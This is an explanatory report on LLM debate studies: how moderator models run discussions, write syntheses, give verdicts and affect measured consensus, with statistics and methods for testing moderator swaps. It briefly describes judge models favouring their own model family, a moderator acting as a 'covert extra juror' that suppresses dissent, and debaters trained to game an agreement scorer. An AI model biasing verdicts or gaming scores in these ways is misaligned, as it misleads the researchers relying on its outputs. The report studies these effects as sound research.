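# Testing whether the results of LLM debates depend on the moderator model

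## What a moderator does in an LLM debate

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to an instruction. In an LLM debate, several of these models answer the same question, then read and respond to one another's answers, usually over a limited number of rounds. Researchers use debates to get more accurate answers to factual and mathematical questions, to check the work of other models, and to look for compromises on questions with no correct answer. The models that argue, revise and vote are called debaters. Many debates also have a moderator, a separate model that runs the discussion, writes a proposal, decides the outcome, or does several of these. "Moderator" refers to a role in the procedure, so the moderator may be another copy of the model used for the debaters.

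The method began as a proposal for training safe AI systems. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested that two AI agents take turns making short statements and a human judge then decide which agent gave the most true and useful information. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model, usually three, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, with no judge.

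### An invented example

Suppose a town wants advice on whether its library should stop charging for overdue books. Three debaters receive the question, each with a different role: the head librarian, a parent who owes fines, and a reader on the waiting list for popular novels. In the opening statements, the librarian argues that fines bring in little money and take up staff time. The parent argues that fines keep families away, and the reader argues that nobody will return a popular novel without them. In the rebuttals, the parent concedes that long waits are unfair, and the reader doesn't change position.

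The moderator now reads the exchange and writes a synthesis, a single proposal that draws on all three positions. Here, the proposal is that the library drops its fines, but nobody with an overdue book may borrow another. Each debater votes to accept or reject it. If all three accept, the debate has reached full consensus. If the reader votes no, the debate counts as a failure in a study that counts only full consensus, even though the other two debaters accepted.

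*Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) applied a longer version of this procedure to moral dilemmas. Its three debaters spoke for the decision-maker, the person most affected by the decision, and a third party. After opening statements, rebuttals and final positions, the moderator wrote a first synthesis, which each debater could accept, reject or accept with modifications. The moderator then wrote a second proposal to address the requested modifications, and the debaters voted yes or no on it.

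### The four jobs

A moderator may choose who speaks and when the debate stops. The moderator in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does both. The debaters, called jurors, search long chains of mathematical reasoning for errors. On each turn, the moderator picks the next speaker and tells it which point to clarify, defend or concede. It gives priority to debaters with an unresolved disagreement and calls back any that have been silent for at least two turns. It ends the debate when a full round brings no new argument, when everyone agrees, or when the discussion starts to repeat itself.

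Wang and colleagues hid the original problem and the chain of reasoning from this moderator. They argue that a moderator with access to them would form its own opinion and become a "covert extra juror", able to suppress a dissenter by never letting it speak. They describe the precaution as a design heuristic and did not test its effect separately. The moderator can still form an opinion, because it reads everything the debaters write about the problem. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the moderator much narrower control. After each round, it either lets the debate continue or stops it and gives an answer.

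Writing the synthesis is a separate job. In the library example and in Cooper and Velásquez's experiments, the debaters vote on a synthesis that none of them wrote. Other systems skip the vote. A small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, sends a user's question to several models and has them review and rank each other's work. A "Chairman LLM" then writes the final response, which is the result whether or not the other models would have accepted it.

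A debate also needs a way to detect agreement. A line of code can do this when each debater picks option A, B, C or D, but free text is harder. In the library example, one debater might propose "no fines, but a block on borrowing" and another "suspend the card instead of charging", and a reader has to judge whether these are the same position. In *Reasoning Jury* that reader is the moderator, which keeps a running record of the debaters' positions. At the end it lists every error that a majority endorsed, along with any that one debater raised and nobody contested. The number of debaters sets the size of a majority, so the moderator cannot change that threshold, but it does read the transcript to establish who endorsed what.

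Finally, a moderator may give the verdict. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), groups of typically three, five or seven debaters argued for at most five rounds in most tasks. If they still disagreed, a moderator that had stayed out of the discussion chose the final answer from their answers and explanations. In a second arrangement, a supervisor model asked questions and gave guidance during the debate, and also made the final decision when one was needed. Such a verdict determines the system's answer but isn't evidence that the debaters agreed.

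Many designs have no moderator. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compares seven ways for debaters to settle a question by themselves. Three require more than half, more than 66%, or all of the debaters to agree on one solution. The other four are voting systems, including ranked voting and a scheme in which each debater divides up to 25 points among the candidate answers. When a program only counts votes, the result cannot depend on a moderator model. In the experiments in *Debate or Vote* (2025), simple majority voting over several models' answers accounted for most of the accuracy gains usually credited to debate.

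### How studies measure consensus

The consensus signal is the measured agreement that a study reports as its result. Studies obtain it in several ways, some of which involve the moderator.

Votes are the most direct signal of consensus, but the same votes can give quite different figures depending on whether one counts debates or individual votes. On their first set of scenarios, Cooper and Velásquez report full consensus in 95% of debates and rejections in 1.6% of individual votes. These figures are compatible because if one debate in twenty fails when one of its three debaters votes no, about one vote in sixty is a rejection. A program can count the votes without error, but the moderator can still affect them because it wrote the proposal that the debaters voted on. A vaguer or more generous proposal might win more votes from the same debaters.

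Matching answers avoid that problem. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the consensus rate as the share of questions that began with disagreement and ended with every debater choosing the same option. Leaving out questions on which everyone agreed from the start matters because they needed no debate. Debaters can also converge quickly by influencing each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of model judges was unanimous on 39.5% of cases before debate and on 95.2% after a single round of seeing each other's opinions. A high consensus rate alone therefore doesn't show that a moderator produced the consensus.

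A third approach compares the debaters' final statements. An encoder, a model that turns a passage into a long list of numbers, processes each statement, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, found an average similarity of 0.88 over 362 three-round debates. A high score does not always mean consensus. Reza presents one debate, about film critics, as a case of polarisation in which consensus broke down, yet its final score was 0.77. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) describes a finer version that scores conclusions and reasoning separately, since two debaters can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. The moderator plays no part in the calculation, but it may have steered the discussion that produced the statements.

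The last approach is to have a model read the text and label each speaker's position. *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares opinion change in groups of people and groups of LLMs, used a model to place messages on a six-point scale of agreement. A manual check of a sample confirmed about 90% of the labels. If a separate model does the labeling, researchers can replace the moderator without changing how they measure positions, but if the moderator labels the transcript itself, replacing it changes both the discussion and the measurement.

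All of these measures record what debaters write. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal workings of four open-weight models, which anyone can inspect, after debaters had given in to a unanimous majority. They found that many of these debaters still internally represented the fact behind their original answer, and concluded that stated consensus can overstate agreement. Below, "full consensus" means only that every debater accepted the proposal.

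### The moderator's model, its prompt and the rules

What a moderator does depends on its model, its prompt, and the rules of the debate. The model is the trained system, such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The prompt is the written instructions the model receives, for instance to stay neutral or to look for common ground. The program that runs the debate sets the rules, which determine how many rounds there are, what each participant can see, and how many votes a proposal needs.

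Changing any one of these while the others stay the same can alter a result. Reza changed only the prompt, casting the moderator as either "Neutral" or a "Consensus Builder" in debates that all ran on one model. Two deliberately contrary debaters ended closer together under the Consensus Builder. Kaesberg and colleagues changed only the rule for reaching a decision, in debates with no moderator. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, their voting rules averaged 56.7 points and their consensus rules 43.6, leaving out one voting rule that often produced no decision.

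In this report, moderator dependence means a change in a debate's result caused by using a different moderator model while everything else stays the same. Researchers test for it with a moderator swap, in which they re-run the moderated stages with another model and compare the results. If they also rewrite the prompt to suit the new model, they can't tell whether the model or the prompt changed the result.

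### Sampling noise, confidence intervals and p-values

A second run of the same study will usually give a somewhat different figure. Language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and Pitre and colleagues ran most of their debates at 0.7 but their moderators at 0 or 0.2, where the output varies less. The choice of questions adds more variation, because another sample of questions would have been a little easier or harder to agree on. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these as two separate sources of error in any test of a language model. Together they make up sampling noise, the variation in a result that comes from random generation and the limited number of debates when the design is unchanged. This noise can be large enough that two tests of one model differ by more than the published gap between two models, according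 to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons.

Take an invented study in which 70 of 100 debates, each on its own question, end in full consensus. The observed rate is 70%, but the rate over all questions of that kind might be somewhat higher or lower. Miller gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a proportion *p* from *n* independent cases:

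standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.046

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval, here from about 61% to 79%. The 95% means that if researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, provided the formula's assumptions hold.

Now suppose that the same team runs 100 new questions of the same kind with another moderator, and 64 debates reach full consensus, a drop of six points. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the moderator made no difference and every other assumption in the calculation held. Here it is about 0.37, so two equally good moderators would produce a gap of six points or more in over a third of such comparisons.

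A large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the assumption of no difference between the moderators, and the data may fit many other assumptions just as well. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists treating such a result as proof of equivalence among the common errors. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 7 points in favour of the second moderator to 19 points in favour of the first, so 100 debates per moderator cannot rule out a difference that most readers would think important. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

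In the library debate, all three debaters accepted a proposal that one particular model had written. Another model with the same instructions might have kept the fines for popular novels, and the parent might then have voted no. When Wang and colleagues kept the same jurors and changed only the moderator model, their juries' scores for finding errors shifted by several points. A reader can therefore ask whether a moderated debate would have reached the same consensus with another moderator.

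## Finding where the moderator can change the result

A debate study often reports a single number, such as the share of debates that ended in full consensus. Working backwards from that number can show where the moderator could have affected it. Each step involves identifying what material went into the calculation, which model produced it, and what that model had read beforehand.

In the library example, the number comes from three votes on the moderator's synthesis, so the moderator can affect the result through what it writes. If it also chose who spoke during the discussion, it influenced the positions behind that synthesis as well. If the debaters instead spoke in a fixed order and voted on a proposal that one of them wrote, the moderator could not affect the number, and there would be no reason to test a different moderator.

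A moderator can change a debate's measured result through its verdict, its handling of the discussion, the text it writes, or the measurement itself. Except for verdicts, little of the evidence comes from changing only the moderator model.

### Verdicts

Papers usually use the term "judge" for a moderator that gives the verdict. A judge may favour answers from its own model or stick to an opinion it had before the debate.

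Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, reported an early sign of favouritism. In their design, an affirmative debater answers a question, a negative debater disputes the answer, and a judge ends the debate once it finds that the right solution has emerged. The questions were Chinese sentences that are easy to mistranslate and arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer. Liang and colleagues counted how often a GPT-4 judge chose each side, with 200 debates in each arrangement:

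| Affirmative debater | Negative debater | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 120 | 77 | 3 |

With GPT-4 on both sides, the judge chose the negative debater almost twice as often. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the affirmative debater falling for the trap and the negative one correcting it. Because the side matters, the fairest comparison combines the two arrangements in which GPT-4 debated GPT-3.5, one with GPT-4 on each side. GPT-4 won 256 of these debates and GPT-3.5 won 129. Liang and colleagues read this as a preference for the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also better at the arithmetic problems. Working alone, it solved 51% of them, against 26% for GPT-3.5, so an impartial judge would also have chosen it more often. Having GPT-3.5 judge the same debates would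 make the two explanations easier to separate, but the published counts include no such arrangement.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran the missing comparison on pairs of answers rather than debates. They took four families of open-weight models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and had a judge from each family compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders. This produced 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. When a judge assessed an answer from its own family, a different model in that family had written it.

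Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that a judge from family *j* gives to answers from family *c*, where 0.5 means an even split. Awuni and colleagues break it down as follows:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

Here *b*(*c*) is the general strength of family *c*'s answers, and *g*(*j*, *c*) is any extra support that judge *j* gives them. Both terms sum to zero across the families. The better measure of favouritism holds family *f*'s answers fixed and changes the judge, which cancels the strength term and leaves 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*). A second measure compares a judge's support for its own family, *f*, with its average support for the other three. This gives 4/3 × (*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)), so a family that writes good answers makes its own judge look biased. On the second measure, Qwen appeared to favour itself by 16 points and Yi not at all.

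Measured this way, all four judges favoured their own family's answers, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. An advantage of this size could change the result of a close debate but would rarely reverse a clear loss. Reversing the order of the two answers also changed the judge's choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs, so a study that always presents one debater first can mistake an effect of order for a preference for a model.

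Hiding the debaters' names doesn't solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, concealing which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the judges' bias towards their own work. One reason may be that judges prefer familiar phrasing, which is still there when the names are removed. In data from Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and the own-family effect shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for that predictability. This is a correlation, and part of the effect remained.

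A judge model unrelated to the debaters may still have made up its mind before the debate. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Two models argued opposite sides for three rounds, then a judge picked a winner or declared a tie. Each judge's share of ties stayed roughly the same whichever models debated. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance however persuasive the transcript. The measurement supports a narrower conclusion, because the share of ties shows how often a judge took a side but not which side it took. A judge could change its mind on many questions while its share of ties stayed constant.

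In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One defended a true statement and the other a false one, and each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both chose correctly about 85% of the time before the debates. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 78.9% and GPT-5.2's rose to 90.4%. The gain was statistically significant, but the loss was not (p = 0.068). Judges favouring their own model family cannot explain the difference, because both debaters ran on the same model.

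Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give some judges a false general belief about the topic. With that belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Human judges, about half of whom started from a false belief, improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. Debate can therefore shift a model judge's stance, but how far and in which direction depends on the model. A belief given in a prompt may be easier or harder to shift than one acquired in training. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also found that judges' prior beliefs played a significant role on subjective questions, which have no correct answer to show which judge went wrong.

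### Discussion

A moderator that gives no verdict can still steer the debaters. It can press one debater to justify a claim while leaving another's unchallenged, or keep asking where they agree but never where they differ.

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza tests this kind of steering by comparing two moderator personas. The topics were 100 posts from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Two debaters, both told to be contrarian and to persuade, argued each topic for five rounds under either the neutral moderator or the Consensus Builder. Reza then measured the cosine similarity between their final positions. The scores varied widely under the neutral moderator, with many between 0.3 and 0.7. Fewer debates finished below 0.7 under the Consensus Builder, and the scores clustered between 0.8 and 0.95.

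Reza presents these results as distributions, without averages, so the size of the shift is hard to state. The averages of 0.88 for Reza's three-round debates and 0.892 for a seven-round version can't be used to measure it, because they come from a separate experiment with less combative debaters on a smaller model, always under a neutral moderator. Debaters who are repeatedly asked to find common ground may move closer in substance, or they may just pick up the same vocabulary, and cosine similarity can rise in both cases. Reza also asked the debaters to rate their own confidence, and the averages stayed between 0.78 and 0.79 across conditions. Reza infers that the moderator changed the conversation but not the debaters' reasoning style, though a model's rating of its own confidence is weak evidence about how it reasons.

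Reza varied the moderator's persona but used the same model, gpt-oss-20B, throughout. The experiment shows that changing a moderator's prompt can change the debate's result through the discussion, but not whether two models with the same neutral prompt would steer the discussion differently. Wang and colleagues did change the moderator model, but their moderator both ran the discussion and issued the final verdict, so the shift they saw could have come from either role.

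The closest test of how different moderator models affect discussion alone used human groups. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* by Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), groups of three divided a donation budget among three charities. Each person proposed a split before and after a five-minute text chat. One study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators under the same short prompt. Another, with 675 people, kept Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly improve agreement in either study, but the facilitators shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. The analysis of shares was exploratory, so the exact figure needs replication. Still, a check that compared only levels of agreement would have missed these shifts.

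In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), the odds that a human group reached complete consensus in a vote were more than four times as high with an LLM facilitator as without one, and facilitated groups exchanged roughly 60% more messages about reaching consensus. Parisi and colleagues may have found a different result because they measured whether three private budgets grew more alike, rather than whether a vote was unanimous. Neither result transfers directly to LLM debaters, which may respond to a moderator quite differently from people.

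The moderator also steers the debate by deciding when to stop. In the library debate, a lenient moderator treats a block on borrowing and a suspended card as the same position and ends the debate in agreement. A stricter one asks the same debaters for another round. The parent then notices that a suspended card would also block e-books and withdraws support, so the debate ends without agreement.

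A stopping rule can even fix the reported number in advance. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of medical questions, a debate ends early once every model gives the same answer, so final agreement is 100% for every question that converged. Agreement in the first round, or the number of times the leading answer changed, is more informative. An early unanimous answer can still be wrong. When debates in *From Debate to Decision* (2026) were set to stop at unanimity, they lasted an average of 1.36 to 1.81 rounds, depending on the subject. Among those that stopped before the final round, accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9%.

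When debaters answer in free text, the stopping point depends on the model that scores their agreement. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) warns that if developers trained debaters to earn high scores from such a model, debates could stop quickly on agreement with no content. The stopping point matters less when debaters converge immediately. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, for instance, unanimity rose by only about four more points after the first round of debate.

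The same model often both stops the debate and decides the answer, as in the design by Hu and colleagues, which makes the effects of the two jobs hard to separate. Liang and colleagues swapped the judge in their translation debates and had professional translators rate the results from 1 to 5. With GPT-3.5 debaters, the average was 3.69 under a GPT-3.5 judge and 3.47 under Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. With Vicuna debaters, the same swap lowered the average only from 3.25 to 3.20. The judge mattered more with the stronger debaters, but because it both ended the debates and extracted the answers, we can't tell from the ratings which job made the difference.

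### Writing the synthesis

A synthesis is shorter than the debate behind it, so the moderator has to drop some positions and reword others. In the library debate, the moderator might leave out the librarian's point about staff time because nobody disputed it. It might also reword "nobody with an overdue book may borrow another" as "reasonable limits on borrowing". The parent and the reader could both accept that phrase while expecting different rules. The vote would then count as full consensus because of the moderator's wording.

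*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared selecting one of several answers with blending them. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, which ranged from debugging code to organ allocation policy. In one condition, a panel of three other models chose the best of the three answers. In another, Claude Sonnet read all three and combined them into one response. The panel then compared each final answer with one Claude Opus wrote alone. A score of 0.5 meant parity with that single model. Selection scored 0.810 and blending 0.179, and selection scored higher on all 42 tasks.

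Maryanskyy and colleagues' explanation is that a selector preserves an outstanding answer, while a blend dilutes it and may join pieces that don't fit together. Their experiment has one round of answers and no debate, compares two procedures rather than two moderator models, and scores quality rather than acceptance. A diluted answer that loses on quality might still do well in a vote, because it gives each debater less to object to. For a consensus study, the 0.179 is evidence that the writing step can change the content a great deal, but it doesn't predict whether debaters would accept the resulting answer.

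*HABERMOLT* by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) comes closer to acceptance. Habermolt is a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. In the deployed version, the agents write candidate statements themselves and rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Low and colleagues took the opinions from 10 deliberations and compared this method with nine other ways of arriving at a single statement. Two judge models scored every statement. For representativeness, the judge read an agent's profile and opinion and decided whether the statement or a baseline suited that agent better. The baseline was a statement written in one step by one model, so it scores 0.50 by definition. For actionability, the judge rated how close the statement came to a usable policy, from 1 to 5. Four of the ten methods show the range:

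| How the statement was produced | Representativeness (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes it, baseline prompt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model writes it, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank candidates (deployed) | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |

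In the first two rows, the same model read the same opinions. Changing one clause in the prompt to ask for named institutions, mechanisms and actions roughly doubled the actionability score. A moderator model that tends to produce concrete proposals without being asked could have a similar effect, although Low and colleagues did not test that.

Low and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two qualities, because a statement that names an actor or a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. The trade-off has exceptions, since the deployed method beat the baseline on both measures. Who wrote the candidate statements made a large difference. When Low and colleagues kept the deployed platform's rankings but counted them with another method, the scores fell only slightly, to 0.57 and 0.88. When a single model wrote the candidates and the agents only ranked them, representativeness dropped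 well below the baseline. The comparison is imperfect, because the platform's statements had accumulated over weeks and the single model's came from one session. Even so, a vote among debaters offers limited protection against the moderator's influence if the moderator wrote all the candidates.

### Measurement

In the table from Habermolt, changing the judge also reversed a result. The specific statement lost to the baseline in about three quarters of the decisive comparisons under the GPT judge, but the same statements won 87% of them under the Claude judge. Low and colleagues conclude that agents do not recognise the specific statement as their own, but the results from only one of the two judges support this. A study with a single judge would have published one of these figures without showing that another judge could reverse the result.

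The problem is worse when the model that shaped the outcome also scores it. Suppose a judge model favors numbered lists. It picks the answer with the best combination of quality and numbered lists, and when it later scores that answer, the lists raise the score. The score confirms the choice because the same bias influenced both. A scorer without that bias would reward only the quality. The same problem occurs when a moderator writes a synthesis and then rates how well the synthesis reflects the debate, or when it ends a debate because it detects agreement and then labels the final positions.

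In the experiment by Maryanskyy and colleagues, the three judges that selected the answers also scored them. To check for circularity, the researchers had outside models score the same answers again. One of these, GPT-4o-mini, called almost every comparison a tie, so their main figures use the other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5:

| How the final answer was produced | Original judges | Independent judges |
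|---|---|---|
| Judges select from three different models | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Judges select from three copies of one model | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| The three different models vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| One model blends the three answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

Under the independent judges, the win rate for selection fell by about a quarter, from 0.810 to 0.611. Its lead over blending fell by 53%, from 0.631 to 0.299, and its lead over voting fell by 67%, from 0.314 to 0.105. Maryanskyy and colleagues report that win rates shrank by 53 to 67%, but that range is the drop in selection's leads over the other two methods.

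Circularity probably explains some of the shrinkage but not all of it, because the blended answers also moved towards 0.5 and no judge had selected those. Claude Sonnet wrote the blended answers and sat on the original panel, but favouritism would have raised their first score, not lowered it. A simpler cause is that the independent judges declared far more ties, 77% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50% for GLM-5. Each tie counts as half a win, which pulls every condition towards 0.5. The order of the conditions stayed almost the same, so the finding that selection beats blending looks sound, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the scorer. The original judges also differed, since the win rate for the same selected answers was 0.958 when Claude Sonnet judged and 0.595 when DeepSeek did.

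Low and colleagues ran into a related difficulty. They first used a GPT model to score all the statements, some written by GPT and others by Gemini, and the win rates swung considerably depending on which model had written each side. They then generated all the new statements with Gemini and scored them with two judges from other companies. A moderator swap can't keep the writer constant, since its purpose is to change the writer, but it can use scorers unrelated to either moderator.

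### A checklist for any debate design

1. Identify the exact material behind the reported number, whether votes, chosen options, final statements or a model's labels.
2. List everything the moderator writes that a debater or a scorer later reads.
3. Check whether the moderator picks speakers, asks questions or ends the debate. If agreement ends the debate, ignore final agreement and look for the first-round figure.
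4. If the moderator gives a verdict, compare its model family with each debater's, and check that the study reversed the order in which the judge read them.
5. Read a few syntheses beside the debaters' final positions. Note which demands disappeared and which became vaguer.
6. Find out which model scores the outcome. If it also moderated, or belongs to a moderator's or debater's family, look for scores from an unrelated model.
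7. Look at what the debaters agreed on as well as how often they agreed.
8. Mark the earliest step that the moderator touches. Everything after that step may depend on which model moderates.

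## Choosing replacement moderators and what to re-run

To test another moderator, researchers can reuse everything in a debate that came before the moderator's first action, but they have to re-run everything from that point on.

### Cached statements and full re-runs

In the library debate, the moderator does nothing until it writes the synthesis, so a new moderator can read the cached opening statements and rebuttals unchanged and write its own proposal. The librarian, the parent and the reader then have to vote again, because they cast their earlier votes on the old proposal.

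Cooper and Velásquez tested their result by re-running only the steps that involve the moderator and the vote that follows. They kept the statements that debaters running on gpt-5.4-nano had already written, and replaced the moderator, gpt-4o-mini, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude wrote new versions of both proposals, and the debaters voted on them. In this design the moderator is used only after the debaters give their final positions, so the partial re-run covers everything it does.

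Giving both moderators the same cached statements prevents one from getting a more conciliatory parent by chance. It also saves money and allows a paired comparison, debate by debate. However, the result then depends on one saved set of statements, which may be unusually easy or hard to reconcile. The debaters also need to vote with the same model version and settings as before, but the vendor may have since updated or withdrawn the model. Re-running the original moderator alongside the new one is safer than comparing the new one with an old figure.

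Caching doesn't work when the moderator takes part in the discussion. Suppose the library's moderator had asked the parent whether a block on borrowing would be acceptable. The saved transcript contains the parent's answer, but another moderator might have questioned the reader instead. Giving that moderator the old transcript would only test how it finishes a discussion that another model ran. A full re-run restarts the discussion from the original question, so it also captures the moderator's effect on earlier turns. Parisi and colleagues had to hold new discussions for every facilitator they compared, because people can't replay a conversation.

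A full re-run can't show which stage produced a difference, and it adds noise because the debaters write new opening statements each time. It can help to do both a full re-run and one on cached statements. If a new moderator lowers full consensus from 80% to 78% on cached statements but to 65% in a full re-run, most of the drop probably came through the discussion, provided there are enough debates to rule out chance.

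A moderator that only decides when to stop is easier to test. In the system by Hu and colleagues, the debaters never see what the moderator writes, so researchers could run every debate to the five-round limit once, save all the rounds, and have each moderator choose where it would have stopped.

Caching also suits a judge that reads a finished debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve a programming problem and another agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the first model defends its solution and nobody criticises it. Their measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. They then gave the saved transcripts for 976 problems to a larger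 judge from the same family:

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.805 | 0.837 | +0.033 |

With the larger judge, the debate score hardly changed, but the advantage of debate shrank by about three quarters because that judge did much better without a critic. If Elasky and colleagues had re-run only the debates, they would have seen no sign that their main finding depended on the judge. When a study reports a difference between two conditions, both need to be re-run with the new judge.

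The smallest re-run keeps the same debates and replaces only the model that scores them. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o scored the same 20 saved outputs, four from each of five methods. All three gave the paper's structured deliberation a higher average score than unstructured debate, but its lead on a ten-point scale varied from 1.60 points under Gemini to 0.58 under Claude and 0.21 under GPT-4o. This kind of check tests whether the scores depend on the judge, but it cannot show what another moderator would have done during the debates.

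### Choosing the models

Replacement moderators should differ from the original in vendor and in capability, preferably one at a time.

The replacement moderator's vendor matters because companies use different training data and methods, and models from one company tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In its largest dataset, which covers 349 models, this rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, after controlling for other shared features. In a dataset of 71 models, the difference was 2.2 points. A replacement from the original vendor may therefore repeat the original's errors and make a result look more robust than it is. Changing vendor reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because more accurate models also tended to share errors.

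Capability matters because a stronger model may write a clearer proposal or keep better track of a long discussion. Swapping a weak model from one vendor for a strong model from another changes both capability and vendor, as when Cooper and Velásquez replaced gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable Anthropic model. If greater capability raised full consensus by eight points by winning over more debaters, but the change of vendor lowered it by eight through less familiar phrasing, the swap would show no change even though both properties matter. Cooper and Velásquez's test still shows whether the result holds with this particular substitute.

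The cause is also ambiguous when a swap does change the results. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses one model to combine the work of several agents on long tasks. Scores generally rose when MiniMax-M2.5 replaced GLM-4.7-Flash in that role. The paper attributes the rise to MiniMax-M2.5 being the stronger model, but the two models also come from different vendors, which could explain some of the difference.

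Four moderators are enough to separate the two properties. For the swap by Cooper and Velásquez, the set might look like this:

| Vendor | Less capable | More capable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4o-mini (original) | a larger OpenAI model |
| Anthropic | a small Claude model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Comparing models within a row shows the effect of capability for one vendor, and comparing within a column shows the effect of vendor at roughly equal capability. A team that can test only two replacements learns most from the larger OpenAI model and the small Claude model, since each changes one property. These comparisons don't establish how far the results apply to other moderators.

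Matching models on capability is difficult because a good writer isn't always a good moderator. *Attention-MoA* (2026) tested several models at combining other models' answers. Scores ranged from 78.33% with Gemini-2.5-Pro to 91.15% with Claude-4.5-Sonnet, even though Gemini-2.5-Pro did well on the same benchmark when it answered alone. General leaderboards are therefore a poor guide. A short pilot on separate debates is better, for instance one that counts how many of the debaters' demands each model keeps in its syntheses.

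At least one replacement should also come from a different model family from all the debaters. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour answers from their own family, and a moderator might similarly favour debaters from its own family when it writes a synthesis.

### Crossing debaters with moderators

A swap with one debater model can't show whether the moderator matters in itself or only in combination with those debaters. A crossed design runs every debater model with every moderator model. Here are invented rates of full consensus for two vendors, A and B:

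| | Moderator A | Moderator B |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters A | 90% | 80% |
| Debaters B | 78% | 88% |

Averaged over the debaters, both moderators reach 84%, so neither is better at producing consensus. But with either set of debaters, the moderator from the debaters' own vendor does ten points better than the other one. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. Its size is the difference between the two rows' differences:

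interaction = (90 − 80) − (78 − 88) = 20 points

A study with only debaters A would have reported that moderator B lowers consensus by ten points, and a study with only debaters B would have reported the opposite. Measuring this interaction between moderator and debaters as precisely as the effect of a single moderator swap takes more debates, because the estimate combines the noise of four consensus rates instead of two.

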